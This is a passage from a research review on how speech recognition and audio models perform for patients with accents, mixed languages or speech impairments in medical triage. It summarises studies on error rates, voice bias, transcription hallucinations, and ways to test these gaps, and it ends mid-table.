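Speech recognition is harder in real clinics than in simulated ones. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) used 162 interviews that staff at an Indian psychiatric hospital had recorded on mobile phones in ordinary wards and consulting rooms. On the 54 interviews in Indian English, word error rates were 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Sarvam (a system built for Indian languages), 47% for Whisper, and 75% for Google's dedicated speech-to-text service.

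Kumar and colleagues examined Sarvam's errors by type of speaker. Across English, Hindi and Kannada together, the error rate was 43% for patients without a degree and 38% for graduates. In English alone, education made no visible difference (32% without a degree, 33% with one). They also report a 61% error rate for English speakers from western India and suggest that these speakers use many abbreviations. That figure comes from a single recording, so it cannot support a conclusion about the region.

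Speech recognition systems have particular trouble with drug names. *MedWER* (2026) tested several systems on 543 recordings of accented English containing real drug names, from a collection of Indian speech. General-purpose systems had error rates 8 to 10 percentage points higher on medical words than overall. MedASR, a system built for medical dictation, got 18.6% of the medical words wrong, compared with 30.6% for the best general-purpose system. But MedASR's overall error rate on ordinary doctor–patient conversation was 42.8%, so a hospital that chose it for its accuracy on drug names could lose much of what patients say about their symptoms.

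#### Two languages in one sentence

Many people with an accent also switch languages as they speak, and an average score can hide how badly speech recognition handles this. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) tested 11 systems on 2,000 utterances that mixed English and Yoruba. Nearly all got more than 97% of the Yoruba words wrong but recognised the English words far better. If a patient described his medication in English and his pain in Yoruba, the transcript could contain the medication and almost nothing about the pain. The recordings were not medical, but *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of voice systems, describes the same pattern in clinical speech, with serious errors in important words even when overall recognition looks acceptable.

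### AI note-taking in clinics

Clinics already use speech recognition widely in AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. A doctor can correct the draft, but a patient using a chatbot alone doesn't have that safeguard. Scribes must also identify who is speaking. *Domain-Aware Speaker Diarization On African-Accented English* (2025) tested eight systems on this task and found that they did worse on clinical conversations than on general ones. Retraining one system on African-accented speech halved its errors, but it still did worse on clinical conversations.

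*Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, lists patients with strong regional or foreign accents among those whom AI scribes might disadvantage. Yet *Beyond Time Saved*, which proposes a broader way to evaluate scribes, reports that most published evaluations have examined mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward appointments. An interpreter doesn't guarantee accurate notes, because scribes can copy the interpreter's mistakes, as they did in the simulated English–Spanish visits described in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*.

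The clearest evidence of how a small recognition error affects a medical note comes from a study of background noise. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added noise to recordings of 272 role-played consultations. Whisper transcribed each version, and the same language model, with the same settings, turned the transcripts into notes with a triage level. Any difference between notes on the same consultation therefore came from the noise.

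Mild office, café and traffic noise raised the word error rate only slightly, from 16.54% to 17.25%, but roughly doubled the share of notes that an AI judge rated unsafe, which was 13.6% without the noise. The triage level stayed the same in more than 90% of consultations, so most of the new errors affected the notes but not the urgency.

Some transcription errors changed facts that triage depends on. One patient said the pain had been intense "for the last two hours", but the noisy transcript had "the last two days", which makes an emergency look less urgent. Another could climb three or four flights of stairs before getting breathless, but the transcript had "three or four steps", which makes a mild problem look severe.

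An accent could cause errors like these, but the mix might be different. An accent changes particular sounds consistently, so speech recognition could miss the same word every time a patient says it, whereas noise can cover any word.

### When the model receives the voice itself

Audio language models may also change their advice depending on the voice, even when the words are clear. *MedVoiceBias* (Tam and Chen, 2025) tested this on 170 clinical cases, using voice-cloning software to read each case in 36 voices. Twelve voices came from speakers chosen for a balance of young and old, male and female. The other 24 came from four young speakers, each in six styles: happy, laughing, sad, confused, carefully enunciated and whispering.

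Six models had to decide whether each patient needed surgery. They received the case as the original text, as a transcript of the cloned speech, or as audio. The table shows how often they recommended surgery when they answered directly.

| Model | Original text | Transcript | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 19.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 21.2% | 31.8% |
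| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 97.6% | 14.8% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 11.2% | 5.3% | 20.6% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 53.9% | 26.5% | 88.8% |

The paper's headline difference of up to 35% comes from DeSTA2.5, whose rate rose by 34.9 percentage points from text to audio. GPT-4o mini's rate fell by 21.2 points, a relative drop of 80%.

These figures compare audio with text, not one voice with another, so they show that the models were unstable but not that they discriminated against anyone. Some models made poor recommendations about surgery even from the original text. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, for example, recommended it for nearly every patient. Misrecognised words do not easily explain why its recommendation rate fell to 14.8% on transcripts, because the average word error rate was only 6.4%.

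Differences between voices were smaller. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B had the largest age gap, recommending surgery for 85.3% of cases in young voices and 73.5% in old ones. Misrecognition may have contributed, because the old voices had a higher word error rate (8.9% versus 6.1%). DeSTA2.5 recommended surgery about 10 points more often for male voices than for female ones.

When Tam and Chen told the models to name the likely disease before deciding, the gender gaps disappeared, but five of the six models still treated young and old voices differently. The gap between text and audio shrank to 1.7 points for DeSTA2.5 but grew from 4.2 to 11.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Emotion had little effect, perhaps because most of the models could barely detect it.

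Tam and Chen did not vary accent in *MedVoiceBias*, so the paper provides no evidence that accent changes medical advice. Two studies from 2026 varied accent but used non-medical questions.

#### The same question in six accents

In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) cloned one male and one female voice for each of six English accents. They used each voice to ask three audio models the same 40 everyday questions, with and without hesitations, and collected 2,880 answers.

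An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then rated the answers without knowing the accent. Neither its helpfulness scores nor its picks of the best and worst of six answers to the same question differed significantly by accent. A difference appeared only when it compared answers two at a time. Answers given to Eastern European voices won 142 of these comparisons and lost 192, excluding ties.

Eighteen people did a version of the best-and-worst task with four answers at a time, and their choices showed clearer differences. The researchers used these choices to estimate a "worth" for each accent, a measure of how strongly people preferred the answers given to it. If two accents have worths *a* and *b*, the chance that someone prefers the answer given to the first accent is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). The last column uses this formula to compare each accent with mainstream US English.

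| Accent of the voice | Worth | Chance of being preferred to the answer given to a US voice |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 0.249 | 55% |
| Mainstream US | 0.202 | – |
| Latin American | 0.157 | 44% |
| Southern British | 0.152 | 43% |
| Chinese | 0.126 | 38% |
| Eastern European | 0.114 | 36% |

The results for Eastern European and Chinese accents differed significantly from those for the US accent. Answers were about equally polite for every accent, but the weaker answers tended to be short and vague. In a medical conversation, a polite but vague answer might leave out the warning signs that should send someone to hospital.

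With only two voices per accent, it is hard to tell whether accent caused the differences in helpfulness. The Eastern European woman got noticeably less helpful answers than the Eastern European man, possibly because of something other than accent in her cloned voice. For LFM2-Audio, misrecognition could also explain the differences, since its word error rate was 57% for the Eastern European voices and 33% for the US ones. The other two models transcribed all the accents about equally well, and the better of them, Qwen3-Omni, varied in helpfulness between accents by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

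#### Multiple-choice questions

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on spoken general-knowledge questions, including some in American, British and Indian English. Accent made little difference to accuracy. With a male voice, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82% for the American accent, 81% for the British and 80% for the Indian. With a female voice, it did slightly better for the Indian accent than for the American. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect, lowering scores by up to 6.75 points across the three languages tested.

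Even so, the models sometimes chose different answers to the same question when the accent changed. Two of them became more consistent when they transcribed the question and then answered from the transcript, perhaps because a transcript removes traces of the speaker. However, the test used clear synthetic speech. If the software misrecognises a real patient's speech, transcribing first could make the advice consistently wrong.

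The two studies are compatible. Medical advice can fail by being wrong or by being correct but less useful, and the multiple-choice test by Wei and colleagues could detect only wrong answers.

### From an accent to a triage decision

A December 2026 search of research papers on arXiv and PubMed found no study that follows accented speech through to a triage decision and reports the results by accent. The search did not cover news or company websites, so it could have missed a test that a developer ran but did not publish as a paper.

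The closest study is Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues' *TriageSim* (2026). Language models simulated nurses and patients in 814 emergency department conversations, and voice-cloning software produced the audio, giving each patient one of four accents. Whisper's word error rate for the patients was 19.4% for Middle Eastern accents, 16.7% for Indian, 14.2% for Australian and 13.2% for Chinese. In one example with a Chinese accent, Whisper transcribed "fall" as "four", an error that could hide how a patient was injured.

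Models then assigned triage levels from the original text, from Whisper's transcripts or directly from the audio. The researchers scored agreement with the correct level from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). On an Australian triage scale, the average was 0.33 for the text and 0.31 for the transcripts, and the one audio model scored 0.28. On an American scale, the figures were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.27.

Transcription errors therefore seem to have done little harm overall, but the models were so poor at the task that there was little accuracy to lose. The loss could also have been larger than average for Middle Eastern accents. The researchers have the recordings and labels to check this, but they did not split the triage results by accent.

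#### Software for emergency calls

Software that analyses speech in emergency calls is already in use. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports a randomised trial of 5,242 calls in which such software recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did alone, but its alerts did not significantly improve the dispatchers' recognition. The main results combine all callers, so they can't show whether the software worked equally well for every accent.

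Galbraith and colleagues designed *TRIDENT* for Caribbean emergency calls. They argue that a frightened caller may shift from standard English towards Creole, which speech recognition handles worst. Their system would therefore move a call up the queue when the transcript is uncertain and the caller sounds distressed. A human dispatcher would still decide how urgent the call was. The researchers have not yet tested the system on real Caribbean calls.

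The design has a weakness that a short calculation shows. The system measures its confidence in a sentence by combining the probabilities of its *N* words or word pieces:

Confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*N*)

The system accepts a transcript if the geometric mean of its word confidence scores is at least 0.7. Suppose it transcribes "I can feel my left arm" with 98% confidence in five of the words but only 40% in "can". The mean is (0.98⁵ × 0.40)^(1/6), or about 0.84, so the sentence passes even though the patient may have said "can't", which would reverse the symptom. Flagging individual uncertain words, especially negations and numbers, would catch this error.

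### Will better speech recognition settle the matter?

Speech recognition has improved quickly, and the choice of system can matter more than the accent. The next table shows word error rates from the study by Adedeji and colleagues. The number after each arrow is the rate after a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, tried to correct the transcript.

| System | Nigerian recordings | UK recordings | US recordings |
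|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 27.4% → 23.9% | 18.4% → 12.2% | 14.2% → 8.5% |
| NVIDIA Canary-1B | 24.1% → 21.0% | 20.7% → 15.3% | 14.9% → 9.8% |
| Soniox | 17.5% → 16.3% | 12.0% → 11.7% | 8.1% → 8.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.2% → 12.9% | 9.3% → 10.4% | 6.2% → 9.8% |

Before correction, Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on the Nigerian recordings than Azure did on the American ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old, and current systems may have narrowed the gap further. A clinic with many Nigerian patients could therefore gain a lot just by changing its software.

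Language models can also work around many transcription errors. In Cuayáhuitl's *A Dataset of Robot-Patient and Doctor-Patient Medical Dialogues* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had to pick the right next sentence in a medical conversation from 20 options. It scored 74.7% with automatic transcripts and 71.1% with manual ones, so recognition errors did not visibly lower its score.

These are good reasons to expect the problem to shrink, but it may not disappear. Correction improved the weaker systems' transcripts most for American speech, which widened their accent gap. Azure's gap between the Nigerian and American recordings, for example, grew from 13.2 points to 15.4. Correction also made Gemini's own transcripts worse in all three countries, probably because it replaced some words that were already right. It also can't reliably catch plausible errors such as "I can feel my left arm".

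Some varieties of English also have very little recorded speech for training speech recognition. Galbraith and colleagues describe a study of Jamaican Patois in which Whisper's word error rate fell from 89% to 30% after training on a new collection of about 43 hours. In the study's formula, the error rate is proportional to the amount of training data raised to the power −0.269, so doubling the data would cut errors by only about 17%. Getting from 30% to 5%, roughly the level for standard English, would take nearly 800 times as much data with a model of the same size. A formula fitted to a small collection may not hold that far, and better methods could need less data, but the estimate shows why progress for American English may not carry over to Patois.

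Better speech recognition also can't remove a bias against the speaker's voice. In the study by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues, two of the three models transcribed every accent about equally well, but the answers still seemed to vary somewhat in quality. If that result holds up with more speakers and medical questions, developers will have to fix the advice as well as the transcription.

In the meantime, a chatbot can read important facts back to the patient: "You can feel your left arm. Is that right?" This catches errors that no confidence score would flag. But the patient has to understand the question, and someone with limited English may simply say yes. Navigators interviewed by Huang and colleagues had seen patients do this with doctors.

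## Speech impairment

An accent is rarely a sign of a person's health, but slurred or halting speech might be. It can be lifelong, or it can be the first sign of a stroke. A voice chatbot therefore has to recognize both what the patient means and how the patient is speaking. Making the software better at working out meaning can make it harder to detect a problem in the speech itself.

### Trouble with sounds and trouble with words

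People with dysarthria, stuttering or voice loss know which words to say but have difficulty producing them. Dysarthria slurs speech and can result from a stroke, cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, which destroys the nerves that control muscles). In voice loss, the larynx (voice box) makes little or no sound, so the person may only be able to whisper. Some people have had their larynx removed because of cancer. According to *Advancing Electrolaryngeal Speech Enhancement Through Speech-Text Representation Learning* (2026), they may learn to speak with air from the gullet, have further surgery that makes speech more fluent, or use an electrolarynx, which supplies the missing vibration.

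Aphasia affects language itself. A woman with aphasia who has chest pain might say "my table hurts", and even a perfect transcript would contain the wrong word. She might also misunderstand the chatbot's next question.

| Condition | How common it is | Would typing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria | About 170 in every 100,000 people | Usually, unless the hands are affected too |
| Stuttering | More than 3 million Americans, about 1% | Yes |
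| Voice problems of any kind | 17.9 million US adults in a year, 7.6% | Yes |
| Aphasia | About 2 million Americans | Often not, because writing and reading may be impaired too |

Alsayegh and Masood (2025) cite the dysarthria estimate in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*. The other figures come from *Quick Statistics About Voice, Speech, Language*, published by NIDCD, the US government's institute for communication disorders. Most of the 17.9 million had a milder problem than losing their voice, and only 9.4 million had a problem that lasted a week or more.

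Typing may not be a practical alternative for people with dysarthria, because conditions that cause it, such as cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease and ALS, often affect the hands as well as the mouth. Alsayegh and Masood note that voice control may be the only way some people can use a computer or phone.

### Recognition of each condition

In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial systems on 732 recordings of eight people with dysarthria. Results depended mostly on how severe the dysarthria was.

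| Severity | Speakers | Best system's word error rate | Worst system's word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

Speech recognition systems built on large language models did no better than conventional ones on severe dysarthria. Deepgram's medical-vocabulary version did slightly worse than its ordinary version on moderate dysarthria. The researchers left out recordings of fewer than three words, such as "yes" and "no", which are common answers in triage.

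Human listeners also struggle to understand severe dysarthria. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026), eight strangers tried to transcribe short phrases spoken by one Czech man. Their character error rate, which is like word error rate but counts letters, was 118%. Four of his own assistants averaged 71%. In *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation*, OpenAI's Whisper did about as well as untrained listeners for three patients. A voice chatbot may therefore be no worse at recognizing the words than a stranger on the telephone, though a stranger can hear that something is wrong.

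For stuttered speech, the error rate depends on what counts as correct. If a patient says "I I want to, um, go", the correct transcript could be those exact words or the intended message, "I want to go". *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) scored 11 transcription systems both ways on 3,430 recordings. NVIDIA's Canary had the lowest error rate on the intended message (13.9%) but 22.0% on the exact words. Another NVIDIA system had the lowest error rate on the exact words (17.2%) but 27.4% on the intended message. Some of Canary's mistakes destroyed the meaning, as when it transcribed a stuttered "I had therapy" as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat."

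Aphasia raises error rates too. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), a study of Dutch speakers, Whisper's error rate was 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for others. A system the researchers adapted had rates of 24.5% and 12.0%. Whisper's rate for individuals with aphasia ranged from 5.1% to 102%. *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an audit of several systems, also found consistently worse results for speakers with aphasia.

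The best recent evidence on voice loss is indirect, because it comes from healthy people whispering. In *Beyond Word Error Rate: A Failure Taxonomy of Streaming Dictation ASR*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested current systems on 107 people who read the same passage aloud and in a whisper. Every system had an error rate of 2.5% or less on normal speech. On whispers, Google's Gemini had an error rate of 1.1% and OpenAI's streaming Whisper 2.1%, but Zoom's system had 25.0%, nearly all of it missing words. A patient who can only whisper might lose a quarter of a message with one product and almost none with another. None of the readers had a voice disorder, so results could be quite different for people who have a damaged larynx or use an electrolarynx. The researchers work for a company that sells dictation software.

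### Text that nobody said

Speech recognition can also add whole sentences that nobody said. In April and May 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia (*Careless Whisper*, 2024). To find invented text, they transcribed each recording twice, since inventions usually differed between runs, and then checked the suspected cases by hand.

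Researchers found that Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of other recordings. They judged 38% of the invented passages harmful because they described violence, made up facts about people or imitated an authority. When one speaker mentioned only that a rescuer was coming, Whisper added "at least one worker who sustained critical shock". A medical chatbot that received this transcript could not distinguish the invented injury from a reported one.

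Long pauses are a likely trigger for the invented text. Whisper generates a transcript piece by piece, with each piece based on both the audio and the text already generated. During a pause the audio contains no words, so the earlier text and patterns learned in training have more influence. That would explain why the invented text included "Thank you for watching!", a stock phrase from online videos. People with aphasia pause a lot while they search for words. On average, 41% of each of their recordings contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers.

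However, pauses probably don't explain the whole gap between the groups. In the study's statistical model, a difference in pauses of that size raises the odds of invented text by about 28%. Longer utterances also raise the odds, but people with aphasia said fewer words per recording (12 versus 16), which lowers their odds by about 20% and nearly cancels out the effect of the pauses. Among people with aphasia, recordings with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% versus 40.6%).

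Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 affected recordings in December 2023, after an update, and Whisper's transcripts of 12 still contained invented text. Nine of those 12 recordings were from people with aphasia. Products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies produced no invented text from the same recordings. The comparison favours these products because the researchers had chosen the recordings for Whisper's failures.

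Later results vary with the model and with how a developer runs it:

- *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which adapts Whisper to write down exact words, produced no harmful inventions on the recordings from *Careless Whisper*, but got stuck repeating itself on ten of them.
- Whisper large-v3 invented text for 86.9% of recordings without speech in a test by Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. Adjusting the model's internal signals cut this to 27.3%.
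- *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) blanked out 30% of the audio in a collection of recordings. Whisper large-v3 inserted 10,365 extra words. Among newer systems built on language models, Qwen3 inserted only 1,353, but the larger version of Granite-Speech inserted 10,187.

Developers often deal with the problem by adding a voice activity detector, a small program that removes audio it classifies as silence. The detector can mistake a weak voice for silence. Mansoor and colleagues measured both effects in October and November 2026.

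| How Whisper was run | Clips without speech that produced text | Word error rate on whispers |
|---|---|---|
| All audio sent to the model | 6 of 10 | 11.5% |
| Silero detector removes "silence" | 0 of 10 | 38.3% |
| TEN detector removes "silence" | 2 of 10 | 14.4% |
| OpenAI's streaming service | 0 of 10 | 2.1% |

The six clips in the first row produced only a stray full stop or "so". Whisper-1, an older OpenAI service that is still available, produced text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." With the Silero detector, a hospital would remove the invented text but lose much of what a patient with a weak voice says. The last row suggests that developers can avoid that trade-off, at least for healthy people who whisper. People with Parkinson's disease often have breathy or even whispered voices, so the choice of detector could matter a great deal to them.

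### Training on impaired speech

Recognition of impaired speech lagged partly because researchers had so few recordings of it. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest suitable public collection in English between 2008 and 2023 had 22 hours of speech from 16 people. The Speech Accessibility Project, run by the University of Illinois, has since recorded many more people. Its first public competition used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. The winning team's system had a word error rate of 8.1% on new speakers, compared with 17.8% for an unadapted Whisper. Around three-quarters of the speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, so this result is weak evidence of accuracy for people who have had a stroke.

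*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes a company's entry in the second competition. The entry was trained on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people. The table shows the entry's character error rates for 41 people whose speech was not in the training data.

| Condition | Speakers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 7.5% | 4.8% |
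| ALS | 10 | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Down syndrome | 7 | 14.7% | 7.0% |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| Stroke | 4 | 20.6% | 8.6% |

Some of this gain may not carry over to medical conversations, because a patient's account of symptoms would consist of new sentences. In a separate analysis, the error rate for new speakers was 2.6% on sentences that also occurred in the training data and 6.4% on new ones. On new sentences from the people who were hardest to understand, training cut the error rate substantially, from 51.9% to 30.6%, but nearly a third of the letters were still wrong.

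Telling a model about a speaker's impairment doesn't improve its transcription. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) gave ten audio language models the speaker's diagnosis or a clinician's detailed ratings of the voice. Transcription accuracy stayed about the same or got worse, so a chatbot that reads "Parkinson's disease" in a patient's record will not understand the patient's speech any better. Training one of the models on dysarthric speech, however, cut its word error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%.

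Developers can also adapt a system to one person. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), training Whisper on 765 sentences from one man cut his word error rate from 30.4% to 12.4%. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) used 1.4 hours of one person's speech and cut the rate from 128.4% to 15.8% on read sentences, though it was still 38.0% on a second test set. In *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria*, a system built for a woman with severe aphasia and dysarthria recognised 72.7% of words, compared with 56.8% for professionals who knew her, but the system only had to choose among 13 words.

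All of this helps people with a lasting impairment, but someone whose speech became slurred an hour ago has no recordings of their slurred speech for a system to train on.

### When the speech is the symptom

Suppose a man tells a voice chatbot, "My arm feels heavy and I'm a bit dizzy." His speech was normal at breakfast, but now he slurs every word. Sudden slurring or trouble finding words is a warning sign of stroke, and he needs an ambulance. If speech recognition transcribes every word correctly, the language model receives text with no trace of the slurring and may suggest a doctor's appointment.

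Transcripts can lose halting speech in the same way. Zheng and colleagues found that the unadapted Whisper tended to leave out hesitations and repeats, and that only three of the 29 best competition systems tended to keep them. The competition did not discourage these omissions, because it scored each transcript against two versions of the correct text, one with the hesitations and one without, and kept the better score. Dictation products offer the deletion as a feature. When Mansoor and colleagues switched on Gemini's clean-up mode, its error rate on the intended message fell from 6.9% to 3.9%, mostly because it removed repeats and self-corrections. This improves a dictated email, but it can remove clinical evidence in triage.

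Broken-off words are especially likely to be missing from transcripts. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) examined how a version of Whisper transcribed speech in which the speaker said a wrong word. Whisper wrote the intended word 43 percentage points more often when the speaker stopped partway through the wrong word than when they finished it.

An exact transcript would keep the repeats and wrong words but lose the slurring. An audio language model could in principle detect slurring, and researchers are starting to test how well such models rate dysarthric speech (e.g. *Beyond Intelligibility*, 2026). Older software can already detect aphasia to some extent. The Dutch study's classifier correctly identified 79% of people with aphasia and 95% of people without it, and the cases it missed were mostly mild. But it learned to distinguish people with aphasia from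 healthy people, not new aphasia from old.

Treating every speech impairment as an emergency would cause false alarms. According to NIDCD, nearly 180,000 Americans acquire aphasia each year, or about 490 a day, and 2 million already have it. That is about 4,000 people with existing aphasia for each new case on a given day. The ratio among a chatbot's users would be lower, because new patients are much more likely to seek help that day. Even so, the chatbot would repeatedly send people to hospital for the way they have spoken for years, whatever they had asked about, and they would probably stop using it.

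The right response depends on whether the speech has changed, and how quickly.

| Usual speech | Speech now | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Slurred since this morning | Call an ambulance |
| Slurred since birth | The same as usual | Triage the complaint itself |
| Slurred since birth | Suddenly much worse | Call an ambulance |
| Clear a year ago | Slowly more slurred over months | See a doctor soon |

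The third case shows why a diagnosis in the patient's record isn't enough to rule out a new cause of slurred speech. A person with cerebral palsy can have a stroke, and someone who has aphasia from one stroke can have another. A chatbot that ignores slurring because of the earlier diagnosis would miss either stroke. Speech recognition adapted to the patient's voice might also hide the stroke from the chatbot, if it turns the extra slurring into a clean transcript.

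The chatbot could ask, "Is this how you usually speak? If not, when did it change?" It would also need to ask about a drooping face or a weak arm. It would need to know when the patient last felt normal, because some stroke treatments work only within hours. Most people with dysarthria can answer these questions, but a person with new aphasia may not understand them, or may say "yes" and mean "no". The chatbot would then have to ask for someone nearby, or treat the failure to answer as a danger sign, as the new dispatch script in Los Angeles did with callers' vague answers. With permission, it could also compare the patient's voice with earlier recordings.

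It is unknown whether any medical chatbot does this. The studies above measured transcription or detection, and none tested how impaired speech affects a chatbot's advice. They cannot show whether a chatbot asks when slurred speech began, how many strokes it would miss, or how often it would needlessly send people with lasting impairments to hospital. They also did not test chatbots on written messages from people with aphasia. Typing avoids speech recognition errors, but the messages would still have wrong and missing words.

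Artificial voices could fill only part of this gap. *AphaVoice* (2026) presents software that imitates the speech of people with aphasia. The target word error rate was 38%, the average that earlier research found for real speakers with aphasia. Software can match that rate without making the errors that people with aphasia make, such as saying "table" for "chest". To test triage, researchers would need messages from people who have aphasia and a record of what each person meant to say.

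## How to test for the effects of a patient's language

To test whether its chatbot misses more emergencies in second-language English, a hospital can have a program reword existing cases, collect real messages from patients, have a language model play the patient, or recruit people to use the chatbot.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made matched pairs | Whether wording alone changes the advice | Whether patients write like that, or what they leave out |
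| Natural messages | How the chatbot handles real wording | Whether a gap comes from language or from different illnesses |
| Simulated patients | Whether the chatbot asks for missing facts, over thousands of conversations | Whether a real speaker would have given the same answers |
| People using the chatbot | Whether people end up choosing the right care | How often rare errors occur, because few people take part |

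The first two designs have opposite weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. Researchers could start with a real message, interview the patient in his first language, and then write two more versions of the message in standard English. One would contain only the facts in the original, and the other would contain everything he said in the interview.

| Version | The chest-pain complaint |
|---|---|
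| His own message | "Since two hours I have pain in the chest, like closed." |
| Same facts, standard English | "I have had a tight pain in my chest for two hours." |
| Full account, standard English | "I have had a tight pain in my chest for two hours, and it is spreading to my left arm." |

If the chatbot recommends an ambulance for the second and third versions but not the first, the wording caused the error. If it recommends one only for the third, the error came from leaving out the arm pain. Fluent patients leave things out too, so the researchers would need to interview some fluent patients before blaming the omission on limited English.

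### Patients played by a language model

A simulated patient can answer a chatbot's follow-up questions, which a fixed message can't do. *PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model the record of a real emergency patient and instructions on how to behave. The 170 records came from a Boston hospital and covered heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, blocked intestine and stroke. The instructions set the patient's personality, memory, confusion and English proficiency, in 37 combinations.

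The three levels of English are a simplified version of the Common European Framework, a standard scale for language learners. A patient with basic English uses short phrases and makes frequent grammar mistakes. If a question contains a difficult word or complex grammar, the patient replies "What?" until the doctor simplifies it. Each patient also gets lists of words it does and doesn't understand.

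GPT-4o mini and four physicians each interviewed 108 of these patients. The model could name five possible diagnoses and the physicians three.

| Patient's English | Words per sentence, with the model | Model's list included the right diagnosis | Physicians' list included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.0 | 66% | 74% |
| Intermediate | 11.0 | 67% | 83% |
| Advanced | 27.0 | 61% | 71% |

Both did worst with the patients who had advanced English, but this may be due to chance or to something else about the patients. Each record had only one level of English, so the rows compare different patients. Each row has roughly 36 conversations, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 15 points. Because of the computing cost, the researchers ran the experiment only once. They were checking the simulator, so they didn't need to isolate the effects of language. A test of those effects would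 need to use each record with all three levels of English.

The physicians rated the simulator 3.89 out of 4 on average. They found five of the 108 conversations disappointing, four of which involved patients with low proficiency, whom they mostly criticised as unnatural or inconsistent. The physicians knew each patient's assigned level, so a high language score means that the patient matched that level, not necessarily that it resembled a real second-language speaker.

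The simulator's patient records don't include a first language, so nothing would prompt a simulated patient to say "constipated" for a cold, as a Spanish speaker might. Kyung and colleagues also removed records that mentioned slurred speech, dysarthria or aphasia, to avoid confusing these with poor English. But 29 of the 170 patients had had a stroke, and the simulator can't test whether a chatbot would mistake sudden aphasia for limited English, which would be a very dangerous error.

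### Later simulators

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gave the same case to different simulated patients. It turned 1,387 exam cases into structured records and had 15 models interview the patients. Accuracy was lower when the patient spoke very limited English and, to a lesser extent, when the patient used what the paper calls "accented" English. "Accented" here meant non-native phrasing, since the test used only text. Accuracy differed by about 7 to 8 points between patients with the least and the most education.

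The instructions for these patients may have changed what they said as well as how they said it. Each included a sample of the patient's speech. The native speaker's sample puts the pain in the upper right abdomen and says that fatty food makes it worse, which suggests a gallbladder problem. The sample for very limited English puts the pain "here" and mentions a "burn feeling", which could suggest acid reflux. The patient with a graduate degree asks directly about gallbladder inflammation. Although the researchers told every patient to answer strictly from the record, some of the gap may still come from some patients giving better clues.

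The least educated patient says "I been having this pain" and "ain't", so the test also mixes dialect with lack of schooling. If a chatbot does badly with this patient, either might be the cause.

Other researchers have reused or revised PatientSim. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) found that PatientSim's patients often gave enough detail for a diagnosis, and introduced a vaguer version that clinicians considered more realistic. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) kept PatientSim's basic, intermediate and advanced levels of English. *MoBayes* (2026) borrowed PatientSim's categories but tested with only plain, overanxious, distrustful, dazed and verbose patients, none of whom had low English proficiency. A developer can therefore truthfully report testing on "diverse patient personas" without having included patients with limited English.

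### Simulated speakers compared with real ones

The best comparison of simulated and real speakers comes from online shopping. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent's success at customer service tasks, such as returning an order, when the customer was a real person in one of four countries and when a language model played the customer. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34.

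| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
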